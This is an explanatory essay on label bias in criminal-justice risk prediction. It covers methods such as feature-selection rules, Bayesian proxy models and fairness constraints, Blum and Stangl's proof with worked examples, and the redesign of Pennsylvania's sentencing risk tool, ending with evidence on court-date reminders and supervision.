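Opposite signs are enough to make a feature harmful, but they are not necessary. For a linear model that gives Z a weight of c, the theorem behind the rule implies that adding Z changes the mean squared error in predicting the true outcome by

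c × [Cov(Y′, Z | X) − 2 Cov(Y, Z | X)],

where both covariances are again averages. The weight c has the same sign as the first covariance. The feature therefore helps only if its covariance with the true outcome has the same sign and is more than half as large. If the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise that is unrelated to the features, the two covariances are equal and adding the feature cannot hurt. The usual advice is then correct.

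### Testing the rule on arrests and on patients

The first test used 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict rearrest. One used age and the number of past arrests, and the other added whether the arrest took place in a police district with disproportionately many arrests.

The data did not show who really committed another crime, so the researchers simulated it. They assumed that the probability of a new offence was

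logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ),

where logit⁻¹ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and Z is 1 in a heavily policed district and 0 elsewhere. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending in an ordinary district. If ρ is −0.5, the chance is 31% in a heavily policed one.

The model without location was better at telling future offenders from other people when ρ was negative, and the model with location was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The arrests in this test are real, but the offending is derived from values of ρ that the researchers chose. The test therefore shows that the better model depends on an assumption about neighbourhoods and crime, but it does not show which assumption is right for that county.

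The second test is stronger evidence because it includes a direct measure of the outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues had released an artificial copy of their hospital data, which preserves the statistical relationships in the original but protects patients' privacy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used it to train two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and one with 128. The smaller model used only features about current health, leaving out past costs and the patient's age, sex and race.

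The researchers then counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these high-need patients, and more Black patients, however many places the programme had. Among equally ill people, those with high past costs probably find it easier to get care. Past costs therefore help to predict future costs but are much less useful for predicting future illness.

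To apply the rule, a designer needs to know something about the unseen outcome. A designer can calculate a feature's covariance with arrest from the records, but not its covariance with crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample of people, even one too small to train a model. Without such a sample, a designer can try a range of assumptions, as the researchers did with ρ, or reason about how the label came to be recorded. The researchers advise particular caution with features that have no direct connection to the risk.

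### Modelling the gap between label and outcome

Leaving out the neighbourhood stops a model from misusing it, but also discards information that could help to interpret an arrest record. In the invented example, someone who knew how policing differed between the areas could tell that a clean record meant more in the first one. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, keep the feature and also model how the true outcome produces the label.

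Their model has two levels. In the arrest example, the first describes how criminal behaviour, u, depends on the level of policing in a neighbourhood, X. The second describes how arrests, y, depend on both. In simplified form,

u = βX + other causes

y = αX + γu + noise.

Here β is the link between neighbourhood and behaviour, γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests, and α is the extra effect of living in a heavily policed place. Nobody observes u. The designer gives each unknown number a prior, which is a range of plausible values weighted by how likely each one is. The computer then combines the priors with the data.

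Substituting the first equation into the second shows why the priors matter. The overall link between neighbourhood and arrests is α + βγ, and the data determine only that sum. Suppose the sum is 0.48 and γ is 0.4. The neighbourhood might have no link with behaviour (α = 0.48, β = 0) or a moderate one (α = 0.4, β = 0.2). More data would not distinguish between these two cases, just as it could not separate unequal policing from unequal offending in the earlier example.

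In simulations, Mikhaeil and colleagues' model predicted behaviour better than Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' models, with or without the neighbourhood feature. It was nearly as accurate as a model trained on the true outcomes, and its errors were unrelated to neighbourhood. But the researchers had centred the priors for β and γ on the values they used to create the data. When they moved β away from its true value, the neighbourhood bias returned. These results therefore show what a designer could do with good outside knowledge of crime, which designers usually lack.

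In their second example, on diabetes, that knowledge is available. An estimated 29% of American diabetics without health insurance have no diagnosis, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If doctors have diagnosed diabetes in 10% of uninsured people and 10% of insured people, dividing by the share of diabetics with a diagnosis gives true rates of about 14% for the uninsured (10% divided by 0.71) and 12% for the insured (10% divided by 0.84). The Bayesian model makes a similar correction for each person, based on the assumption that uninsured people must have more severe symptoms before they get a diagnosis.

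Mikhaeil and colleagues could test the result because the national survey they used had also measured people's blood sugar. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and adding insurance status made the underestimate worse for the uninsured. The Bayesian model's predictions closely matched the true rates for both the insured and the uninsured. The share of people correctly classified rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, so the main benefit was that the model no longer underestimated the risk of uninsured people.

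More recent methods also rely on outside information. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets a designer write assumptions about label bias as logical statements with probabilities, such as the chance that bias caused a true "yes" to be recorded as "no". As in the Bayesian model, other people can see and dispute these assumptions.

*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) recovers the true outcome using other variables that the source of the bias does not affect. For violent crime, hospital admissions for stab wounds might serve this purpose, since they do not depend on where police patrol. They would show where the violence happened but not who committed it.

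*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses at least three imperfect labels for the same hidden fact. The paper is mainly about labels that people or language models assign to data, but the reason for needing three is general. Each yes-or-no label has two unknown error rates, and the base rate is also unknown. With two labels there are five unknowns, but the four possible combinations of answers give only three independent frequencies. With three labels there are seven unknowns, and the eight combinations give seven independent frequencies. In the simplest case, where the labels' errors are independent, that is enough to estimate the error rates and the base rate.

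For crime, the labels might be arrests, victims' reports and people's own accounts of what they have done. The errors in these labels are unlikely to be independent. If nobody reports an assault to the police, it will usually be missing from both the arrests and the victims' reports.

### Measures of crime that do not depend on arrest

Criminal justice has a few measures comparable to a hospital's records of illness. One is missed court dates, as in the New York bail research. Another is speeding, which a study cited by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues estimated from the movement of drivers' mobile phones. The number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after the researchers accounted for how often drivers sped. A study in Seattle used surveys and direct observation to estimate the racial mix of people delivering drugs. It found that Black people were more likely to be arrested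 for delivering drugs because of where police concentrated their resources.

Evidence of this kind, such as victim surveys, usually describes places or groups. It has no label for each defendant, so a developer could not simply retrain a courtroom tool on it. But it could provide the missing numbers in a model like the one for diabetes, where published rates of undiagnosed illness were enough. Zilka and colleagues' estimates of unobserved offending come closest to providing such numbers for risk assessments.

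Self-reports describe individuals. In the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, for example, Americans have answered questions about their own offending. Researchers could in principle link such answers to arrest records to create the small, better-labelled sample that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend. But people may hide serious crimes, and if members of one group hide more than others, the new label is biased too. A survey of the general population would also include few people like the defendants who appear in court. Mikhaeil and colleagues conclude that the true crime rate remains "empirically inaccessible" even with self-reports.

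The closest counterpart to the hospital's change of label is a model that predicts who will be shot. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2024) trained it on Chicago police records to estimate each person's risk over the next 18 months. The features came from arrest and victimisation records for almost 644,000 people, so they could reflect biased policing. The label, whether a person was shot, was much less exposed to that bias, presumably because few gunshot wounds go unrecorded.

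Almost 17% of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk were shot within 18 months, which Heller and colleagues put at 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. The people the model predicted would be shot and the people who were shot had almost the same demographic make-up. This is consistent with Corbett-Davies and Goel's view that biased features are easier to deal with when the label is accurate.

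With the new label, the model estimates a person's risk of being shot, while a bail judge asks whether a defendant is dangerous. Heller and colleagues see legal, ethical and practical barriers to using the predictions in law enforcement, and propose using them to offer social services instead. They calculate that a programme that halved the risk of being shot would be worth up to $190,900 for each of the 500 people.

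## Equal true-positive rates as a correction: a proof and its conditions

A court that has only arrest records cannot switch to a better label as the hospital did. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained on biased labels with the right fairness constraint still learns the rule that is most accurate on the true labels. The designer does not need to see any true labels or know how large the bias is. Their proof is the strongest theoretical argument that training can undo bias in the data.

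### A worked example

Blum and Stangl consider decisions such as hiring and lending, where a model is used to identify people with a favourable outcome, such as doing a job well. They assume that the data describe group A accurately but misrepresent group B in one or both of two ways. Some favourable cases from group B may be missing, which they call under-representation bias. Others may be wrongly labelled unfavourable, which they call labelling bias, for example because a prejudiced manager gave good workers poor ratings.

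The equal opportunity constraint requires the model to have the same true-positive rate in each group. This rate is the share of people with the favourable outcome for whom the model correctly predicts it. The designer has to calculate the rate from the recorded labels, because there are no others.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and their features divide them into a promising half and an unpromising half. In truth, 80% of the promising people and 20% of the unpromising people have the favourable outcome. The most accurate rule accepts the promising half, rejects the rest, and is wrong about 20% of each group. Then someone changes half of group B's favourable labels, chosen at random, to unfavourable.

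| Group B | Promising half | Unpromising half |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| True favourable outcomes | 400 | 100 |
| Favourable labels in the data | 200 | 50 |
| Unfavourable labels in the data | 300 | 450 |

Measured against these labels, the best rule makes 350 errors in group B, because it accepts 300 people with an unfavourable label and rejects 50 with a favourable one. A rule that rejects everyone in group B makes only 250 errors. Ordinary training minimises recorded errors, so it produces the rule that rejects the whole group.

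Equal opportunity prevents this. The best rule meets the constraint because it accepts 80% of the recorded favourable cases in each group (200 of 250 in group B and 400 of 500 in group A). A model that rejected all of group B would have to reject all of group A too. Compared with the best rule, it would make 100 fewer recorded errors in group B but 300 more in group A. Training under the constraint therefore produces the best rule, unless group B makes up more than three quarters of the population. Judged by the true labels, the model is then right about 80% of group B instead of 50%.

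The flipped labels in this example are an extreme case, but milder label bias also does harm. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that flipping some of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels lowered that group's true-positive rate on every dataset tested. Label bias did more harm than leaving members of the group out of the data.

### How the proof works

The proof depends on favourable labels being flipped at random, so that promising and unpromising people are affected at the same rate. If a rule selects 400 of the 500 people with favourable labels, flipping half of those labels leaves 200 selected out of 250, and the true-positive rate is unchanged. Randomly removing favourable cases has the same effect. The best rule therefore always meets the constraint, however many favourable labels are wrong or missing, as long as some remain.

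Blum and Stangl then show that no other rule that meets the constraint has fewer recorded errors. They take any other such rule and adjust it, without increasing its recorded errors, until it differs from the best rule only by rejecting more people in both groups or only by accepting more in both. The adjusted rule's recorded error lies on a straight line between that of the best rule and that of rejecting everyone, or accepting everyone. The lowest point on a straight line is at one of its ends, so only those three rules need comparing.

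Write r for group B's share of the population, η for the best rule's error rate and ν for the share of group B's favourable labels that are flipped. Write β₊ and β₋ for the shares of group B's favourable and unfavourable cases that remain in the data. The best rule has fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0.

With the numbers in the example, this becomes 0.6(1 − r) − 0.2r > 0, so r must be below the limit of three quarters. A similar inequality rules out accepting everyone. Both inequalities hold for any amount of bias if group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time.

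The theorem also makes three assumptions about the world:

- The true base rates are equal, and the best rule accepts the same share of each group.
- The best rule is wrong equally often in both groups, and equally often about the people it accepts and the people it rejects.
- Within group B, the bias strikes favourable cases at random, whatever their features.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, loosen the second assumption. They let the best rule's error rate vary from person to person, up to a limit. If the limit is 20%, everyone's true chance of the favourable outcome must be below 20% or above 80%. For data without such a gap, they consider a model that may make no prediction in doubtful cases. Their guarantee then covers only the people for whom the best such model would make a prediction, and that model must itself satisfy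 equal opportunity.

Many defendants are likely to fall in the doubtful range. The theorem also gives both kinds of error equal weight, which means a cut-off of 50%. The proof does not show that the constraint would find the right rule for a court that uses a different cut-off.

### Applying the constraint to arrests

In criminal justice, the favourable outcome is staying out of trouble. Labelling bias then means that police arrest people who have done nothing a court should worry about, as Mayson says New Orleans police did to Black men. Equal opportunity requires that, among people who stay out of trouble, the tool labels the same share of each group low-risk. This is the same as requiring equal false-positive rates, the standard that ProPublica applied to COMPAS and that Mayson rejects as a measure of equal treatment. Blum and Stangl instead argue for the constraint as a way to find the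 most accurate rule.

The same constraint left residual unfairness in Kallus and Zhou's test on New York's stop-and-frisk records. The third assumption fails there because police did not choose at random whom to stop.

Police also make the opposite mistake of missing people who do offend, and this changes which error rate the designer should equalise. Suppose each group has a high-risk half, of whom 80% offend, and a low-risk half, of whom 20% offend. Police record every Black offender but only half of the white offenders, again at random. The table shows how the best rule, which labels the high-risk half high risk, would appear to perform if judged by the police records.

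| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk labels, among people with no recorded offence | 400 of 500 (80%) | 450 of 750 (60%) |
| High-risk labels, among people with a recorded offence | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |

The best rule now has unequal false-positive rates, because the white people with no recorded offence include 250 offenders. Its false-negative rates are equal, because everyone with a recorded offence did offend. The designer should therefore calculate the error rate among the people whose labels are reliable. Requiring both error rates to be equal, known as equalised odds, would exclude the best rule in this example and in the first one.

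The theorem requires accurate labels for one group, and arrest records may not provide them. Suppose police caught half of the Black offenders and a quarter of the white ones, as in the earlier example of unequal policing. Measured against the arrest records, the best rule would make 775 errors across the 2,000 people, while a rule that labelled everyone low risk would make only 375. The second rule also meets the constraint, because it identifies none of the recorded offenders in either group, so training would produce that rule. Sharma and Deshpande show that random label flipping preserves the order of risk within each group, even when it affects both groups. The model could still rank people correctly within each group, but setting the cut-off would require outside information.

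Random error is also a strong assumption about policing. It requires that, among people who stay out of trouble, the chance of a needless arrest is unrelated to neighbourhood, past arrests or anything else the model uses. Suppose that all 250 wrong labels in the first example belong to promising people in group B. The best rule then accepts only 150 of the 250 recorded favourable cases, or 60%, against 80% in group A. With groups of equal size, the way to meet the constraint that loses the least accuracy is to reject a quarter of group A's promising people. The model then classifies group B correctly but wrongly rejects 100 people in group A.

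### Correcting the data with weights

A designer who assumes equal base rates can also change how much each case counts in training. In the first example, half of group A but only a quarter of group B has a favourable label. Counting each favourable case in group B three times makes the 250 favourable cases balance the 750 unfavourable ones. In the promising half of group B, the 200 favourable cases then count as 600, against 300 unfavourable ones, so a model trained in the ordinary way accepts that half. In the unpromising half, the 50 favourable cases count as 150, against 450 unfavourable ones, so the model rejects that half.

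Any weight between 1.5 and 9 would lead to the same decisions, so a rough estimate of the bias is enough to make them. The scores would still be inaccurate, because no single weight corrects them for both groups. With a weight of three, the model estimates the promising people's chance at 67% instead of 80%, and the unpromising people's at 25% instead of 20%.

Reweighting can also miss bias entirely. Blum and Stangl consider a group in which a quarter of people have the favourable outcome and the best rule makes no mistakes. Among 1,200 people, that is 300 favourable cases and 900 unfavourable ones. If half of the favourable cases are mislabelled as unfavourable and two thirds of the truly unfavourable cases are missing, the data contain 150 favourable labels and 450 unfavourable ones. The favourable share is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. But rejecting everyone and using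 the best rule each produce 150 recorded errors. Training under equal opportunity still finds the best rule.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, offer a method that finds the weights automatically. They assume that the true labels satisfy some definition of fairness, such as equal rates of favourable outcomes, and that whoever assigned the training labels stayed as close to the true ones as the bias allowed. If the definition is equal rates, these assumptions imply that the bias changes the odds of a favourable label by the same factor for everyone in a group. The method trains a model, measures the gap between groups in its predictions and gives more weight to favourably labelled cases in the group with too few favourable predictions. It then retrains the model and repeats these steps to close the gap.

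On the COMPAS data, the method reduced Jiang and Nachum's measure of the gap from 0.20 to 0.02, while the error rate rose from 31.5% to 35.4%. They measured errors against recorded reoffending, so the result cannot show whether the model became better or worse at predicting crime.

Their test on images of handwritten digits had correct labels to compare with. They changed the labels of a random fifth of the training images to "2". Ordinary training then classified 88.2% of new images correctly, and their method 96.2%, close to the 97.9% achieved with correct labels. But they had given the method the true proportion of 2s, 10%. The test shows how much a designer can do with a known base rate, but a designer working with arrest records doesn't know the base rate.

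### An assumption that the data cannot confirm

Mayson objected to adjusting a model's outputs because designers rarely know the size of the distortion. Equal opportunity does not require them to know it, but the proof relies on an assumption about the groups' true rates that the records cannot confirm either.

The records for group B in the first example would look the same if every label were correct and only 40% of promising people and 10% of unpromising people had the favourable outcome. Training would produce the same models, but their accuracy for group B would differ.

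| Accuracy for group B | Ordinary training (rejects everyone) | Equal opportunity (accepts the promising half) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the favourable labels are wrong | 50% | 80% |
| All the labels are correct | 75% | 65% |

If the labels are correct and the favourable outcome is not offending, the constrained tool classifies 500 people as low risk, and 300 of them go on to offend.

A designer who is unsure which row is true can still make a choice. The constraint gains 30 percentage points in the first row and loses 10 in the second. If all errors are equally bad, it is the better choice whenever the first row has more than a 25% chance of being true. This partly answers Mayson by showing that a correction can be worthwhile without certainty. But the designer needs outside evidence to judge that chance. A court that thinks missing a violent offender is much worse than detaining a harmless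 person would also need the chance to be higher than 25%.

Blum and Stangl defend their assumption by pointing to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Drug use fits that description, but violent crime may not.

The constraint can also harm group A when base rates differ, even if every label is correct. If p is the share of a group that the best rule accepts, its true-positive rate is

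(1 − η)p / [(1 − η)p + η(1 − p)].

With an error rate of 20%, the best rule has a true-positive rate of 80% in group A, where half the people are promising, and 57% in group B, where a quarter are. It therefore fails the constraint that these rates be equal. If each group has 1,000 people, the model meets the constraint with the fewest extra errors by rejecting 143 of group A's 500 promising people, 114 of whom would have had the favourable outcome.

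Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, found severe failures of this kind in simulations. The simulations used equalised odds, which Blum and Stangl prove also works when the only bias is missing favourable cases. In one simulation, the best rule accepted 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, and 40% of the minority's favourable cases were missing from the training data. The model constrained by equalised odds agreed with the best rule on only 42% of minority cases, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

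Even with equal base rates, the correction needed a lot of data. With 300 training cases, the constrained model agreed with the best rule on 84% of new cases, averaged across different amounts of bias. Agreement rose to 94% with 3,000 cases and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 cases, ordinary training did better than constrained training when 20% or less of the minority's favourable cases were missing. The simulated outcomes were so noisy that even the best rule was wrong 40% of the time, but the model had only seven parameters. A more complex model would usually need still more data.

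### Tests against better labels

One real dataset of 856 students has both true and biased labels. The true labels record whether each student passed an exam. For the biased labels, researchers primed people to be biased against male students, then asked them to guess from a student's details whether the student would pass.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, trained models on the guesses using a range of fairness methods. Fairer models were less accurate when checked against other guesses, but more accurate when checked against the exam results. The methods that seemed to balance fairness and accuracy best on the guesses did worse on the exam results. This supports Blum and Stangl's claim that a constraint can improve true accuracy, although the dataset is small and does not test their theorem directly.

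*ProbLog4Fairness* used the same students to compare fairness constraints with a model of how the bias arose. When supplied with the size of the bias, its method predicted the exam results better than the constraints did. In simulations where the groups really differed, methods that required equal rates of favourable predictions removed the real difference along with the bias. The new method kept the real difference, and small errors in the assumed size of the bias did little harm. But the biased data alone are consistent with more than one size of bias, so a designer can't determine the size from them.

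Evidence from hiring is less encouraging. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues using data from a large experiment on age discrimination by employers. Models trained on data with equalised base rates looked fair by conventional measures. After the researchers corrected the labels in the test data, a disparity of ten percentage points remained, and in some cases the measured discrimination reversed direction. This may be because employers' bias depended on other details of the application, so a single adjustment for each age group could not remove it.

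Non-random errors can also make a model look fairer as it becomes less fair. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied models that outline objects in pictures, and deliberately distorted the outlines used as labels. When the level of distortion in one set of photographs rose from 50% to 75%, the measured accuracy gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points. Training the model to close the measured gap could have widened the true one.

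Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, recommends checking the size of the gap between groups' rates of positive predictions before applying a constraint to equalise them. In eight evaluations, including one on COMPAS, Narla tried to equalise these rates by setting a separate cut-off for each group. This narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases where it had been large, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where the groups had been nearly equal. A large gap in predicted rearrests would pass this check whether it came from biased policing or from a real difference in offending.

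## Pennsylvania's sentencing tool: redesigning the target, the inputs and the response

The corrections tested so far change how a model learns from biased records. A state can also change what its tool predicts, which facts it uses and what happens to people after it scores them. Pennsylvania changed all three during nearly a decade of argument over its sentencing tool.

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's Commission on Sentencing, which writes sentencing guidelines, to adopt a risk assessment for judges. The stated aims were to make sentencing fairer and reduce the state prison population, according to WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019). The law let judges use the tool to estimate the risk of reoffending, decide whether a case needed a fuller assessment and find candidates for alternatives to prison. The commission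 published five proposals between 2015 and 2019.

### From arrests to convictions

Early versions of the tool counted a defendant's county of residence as a risk factor. *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) objected that Black Pennsylvanians are more likely to live in heavily policed cities, while many white residents live in rural counties with no full-time local police. The commission dropped county as a factor and replaced past arrests with past convictions.

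That second change reduces accuracy, because a past arrest helps to predict another one even if no court convicted the person. Some of the lost accuracy may not matter, because past arrests can improve a forecast of arrests without improving a forecast of crime.

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (April 2018) still used rearrest as the label. The commission planned to adopt it on 14 June 2018, the day after the last of three public hearings. Dozens of speakers attacked it at the Philadelphia hearing. The commission issued a revised proposal in November and held five more hearings in December. Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) counts more than 100 submissions between 2017 and 2019, most of them strongly negative. Some came from probation officers, who expected extra work and no extra money. In response to the criticism of arrest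 data, the commission changed the label to a rearrest that leads to a conviction.

| | April 2018 proposal | Version in force since July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Label, over three years | Rearrest, or return to state prison for breaking the conditions of release | Rearrest that leads to a conviction |
| Scales | Nine for reoffending in general, one for crimes against a person | One for reoffending in general |
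| Share of people labelled high risk | About 16% | About 4% |
| What the judge sees | A summary of the person's risk | A note recommending additional information |

Counting reconvictions instead of rearrests removes the bias from groundless arrests that courts throw out, but not the bias from police catching a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in another. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 Black people and 200 of 1,000 white people reoffend, and that police arrest 100 of the Black reoffenders and 50 of the white ones. Police also arrest 40 innocent Black people and 10 innocent white people, which brings the totals to 140 Black rearrests and 60 white ones. If courts convict 70% of the guilty people who were arrested and none of the innocent ones, there are 70 Black reconvictions and 35 white ones. The Black group now looks twice as risky as the white group instead of 2.3 times as risky,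 although the two groups reoffend equally often.

Conviction records in Pennsylvania also differ by race. In a study for the commission, *Prior Record Score, Disparate Impact, & Recidivism in Pennsylvania*, Chen, Gunathilake and colleagues (2022) analyzed more than 1.2 million sentencing records from 2001 to 2019. Black people tended to have higher prior record scores than white people, even though they were younger on average and had had less time to build up convictions. The study does not establish how much of this difference comes from policing, prosecution or offending.

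The commission kept gender as a feature after testing the tool without it. In its data, 35% of men and 26% of women reoffended. Leaving gender out raised the share of women labelled high risk from 7.9% to 14.0% and lowered the share labelled low risk from 30.5% to 17.3%, while men's results stayed the same. Mayson makes a similar point about arrests in New Orleans, that a record can mean different things for different groups. Race is not among the tool's seven factors, and American courts would review the use of race more strictly than the use of gender.

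### Why the commission gave up on predicting violence

The April 2018 proposal had a separate scale for crimes against a person, including simple assault. About 11% of people were rearrested for such a crime within three years. The commission found that too many of the people it predicted to be high risk were never rearrested for one, so it planned to tell judges only when someone was low risk. Those low-risk predictions were right 96% of the time, but simply labeling everyone low risk would have been right 89% of the time.

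The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's fifth proposal, *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), put the rate at slightly under 5%. The commission had asked a team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University to review the tool. They advised against using the scale even to identify low-risk people, and the commission agreed. Using convictions instead of arrests as the label had made prediction harder. A conviction is better evidence of a crime, but there are fewer convictions to learn from, and predicting rare events produces many false positives.

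Judging by Chen and colleagues' later figures, better statistics would not have helped much. Fewer than 3% of people convicted of a violent crime were convicted of another within three years, and people in the lowest category of prior record accounted for more than half of all violent convictions.

The tool therefore predicts reoffending in general, including any misdemeanour. The students found this scale much better at identifying low-risk people than high-risk people, since 48% of those it predicted to be high risk did not reoffend. Only about a third of everyone in the data reoffended, so about a third of high-risk labels assigned by coin toss would have been right, compared with 52% of the tool's. The ACLU of Pennsylvania's claim that the high-risk label was no better than a coin toss is therefore misleading.

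The commission's defence was also weak. It replied that the tool had correctly identified 77% of the people who reoffended. But that figure comes from a table in which 45,852 people are split almost in half and the upper half is labelled high risk. The commission proposed to apply that label to only about 4% of people, and a group that small cannot contain 77% of reoffenders when a third of people reoffend.

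### From a score to a flag

The commission wanted judges to order a fuller report on people with unusually high or low scores, covering matters such as employment and addiction that might make them suitable for treatment or another alternative to prison. It had never meant the score itself to lengthen or shorten a sentence, but critics doubted that a judge who had seen a high-risk label would ignore it. The state bar association urged the commission to reject the tool. It added that if the tool's purpose was to prompt reports, judges did not need to see the risk assessment.

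The commission accepted this advice. It raised the high-risk cut-off from 10 points to 12, on a scale that runs to 18, and replaced the summary with a note on the sentencing form that is the same for high-risk and low-risk people. The commission estimates that 18% of people are low risk and 4% are high risk, so about four in five notes are for low-risk people. One judge told Pruss that colleagues might read the note as a warning, but that reading would usually be wrong.

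The commission published the adopted version in September 2019. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, courts had to use it from 1 July 2020, after six months of training. Judges must consider any additional information they receive, but the rule does not require them to order a report.

Few judges seem to have changed what they do. Pruss interviewed 15 in five counties, and only two regularly looked at the note. Neither could recall it affecting a decision to order a report. Another judge could not believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview. The pandemic had disrupted training, and judges already had habits about when to order reports. Many found the reports unhelpful. A report could also take 60 days or more, so ordering one for a low-risk defendant might keep that person in jail longer.

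Fifteen volunteers are a small sample, and Pruss has campaigned against such technology. But the commission's own 2021 analysis, which Pruss cites, also found no change in how often judges ordered reports. Judges who agree to discuss a risk assessment are probably more interested in it than most judges, so their indifference is stronger evidence that others are indifferent too.

A 2019 bill would have removed the legal requirement for the tool, but the requirement was still in the state's statutes in 2026. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing still listed the tool on its *Risk Assessment* page that year, and it has published a revalidation of the tool. A revalidation tests whether scores still predict reoffending, not whether the note affects any sentence.

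*Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) describes persistent public distrust of the tool over race, gender and due process, despite the many hearings and published reports.

### Mayson's proposal

Mayson wrote while the commission was still deciding, and mentions its December 2018 hearings. Mayson's first requirement is that courts predict only harms serious enough to matter, and only where the data represent them fairly. If no data fairly show who commits serious crime, Mayson argues, there is "no basis for predicting serious crime at all", and a court may not predict arrests for any offense instead just because they are easier to count.

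Pennsylvania did almost the reverse, giving up on predicting violence but continuing to predict crime in general. The commission dropped the scale for crimes against a person because it produced too many false positives. Mayson's test concerns a different problem, racial distortion in the data, and a label can have either problem without the other.

Where the data are fair, Mayson would leave the scores accurate for every group, even if some groups then score higher. Officials can then treat the disparity as a sign that something has exposed one group to more risk, and look for the cause. Chen and colleagues recommended this kind of research into why Black people in Pennsylvania have higher prior record scores. They also found that Black people received longer sentences on average than white people with similar records and offences, so part of the disparity arises at sentencing.

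The last part of the proposal concerns how officials respond to risk. Mayson would have them offer support whenever possible, and restrain people only when support is not enough. Over time, support could reduce the poverty and other conditions that produce risk. More immediately, a high score would do less harm to the people who receive it.

The response also determines how accurate a score needs to be. Suppose a tool picks out 100 people, of whom 15 will commit a violent crime. Detaining all of them means jailing 85 people who would not have committed one. If the county instead offers each of them a $2,000 programme that prevents a fifth of those crimes, it prevents three crimes for $200,000, or about $67,000 each. That may be good value, and the other 85 people lose nothing. A score that is too inaccurate to justify detention can still be accurate enough to justify an offer of help, as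 with the Chicago model that predicts who will be shot.

A biased label can still do harm when predictions are used to offer support. In the hospital programme, patients whose needs the algorithm understated missed out on care. If arrest data overstate Black people's risk, a programme that uses them will offer more help to Black people and miss white people with the same needs.

### Danger, cost and surveillance

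The most obvious objection to Mayson's rule is that some danger is too immediate for support to prevent. A job programme will not protect a woman whose former partner has threatened to kill her tonight. The rule is only a default, so it allows restraint in such a case, but someone must still decide which cases qualify. In 2020 and again in 2023, Pennsylvania's commission recommended an Ontario checklist to help judge whether a domestic violence defendant poses a threat to the victim. This is closer to Mayson's standard than a forecast of any crime, because it assesses the risk of a specific harm to an identified person.

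Support also costs money. The commission estimated that its tool would flag about 9,750 cases a year, and one probation officer described it to Pruss as "another unfunded mandate". Detaining fewer people may not save a county enough to pay for treatment, especially if the savings go to a different budget. Cost is a weaker objection to cheap forms of help.

A third worry is that help will turn into surveillance. A defendant who must attend counselling can break the rules by missing an appointment, and officers who supervise more closely will see more violations. The April 2018 label counted a return to prison for breaking the conditions of release as reoffending. Intensive supervision could therefore have raised a person's recorded reoffending without any new crime, and a model retrained on the records would have rated similar people as riskier. The adopted label excludes such violations.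 The simplest protection for defendants is to make help voluntary and not punish anyone who turns it down.

### What reminders and supervision achieve

The best evidence for support comes from court date reminders. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) studied people in New York City with summonses for low-level offences. In a randomised trial, text messages before the court date reduced missed appearances by 21%. A clearer summons form, which they tested without randomisation, reduced them by 13%.

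*Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (Chohlas-Wood et al., 2025) reports a trial with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California.

| | No reminders | Text reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Clients with a warrant for missing court | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Clients jailed for missing court | 6.6% | 5.2% |

For every 1,000 clients, the messages prevented about 24 warrants and kept about 14 people out of jail. Earlier trials elsewhere had mixed results, and most clients who would have missed court without a reminder evidently still missed it with one. But a text message costs very little and does not restrict anyone's freedom.

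A court can send reminders to everybody, so reminders need no risk assessment. Risk scores are more useful for allocating help that is scarce or expensive, such as places in a treatment programme, but the reminder trials do not show that such programmes work.

The evidence for supervision is less encouraging. Under New York City's supervised release programme, judges can have defendants report to social workers instead of setting bail. A 2020 evaluation by the research organisation MDRC found that people in the programme came to court and avoided rearrest about as often as similar people for whom judges had set bail. That supports using the programme instead of bail, but it does not show that supervision works better than releasing people without conditions.

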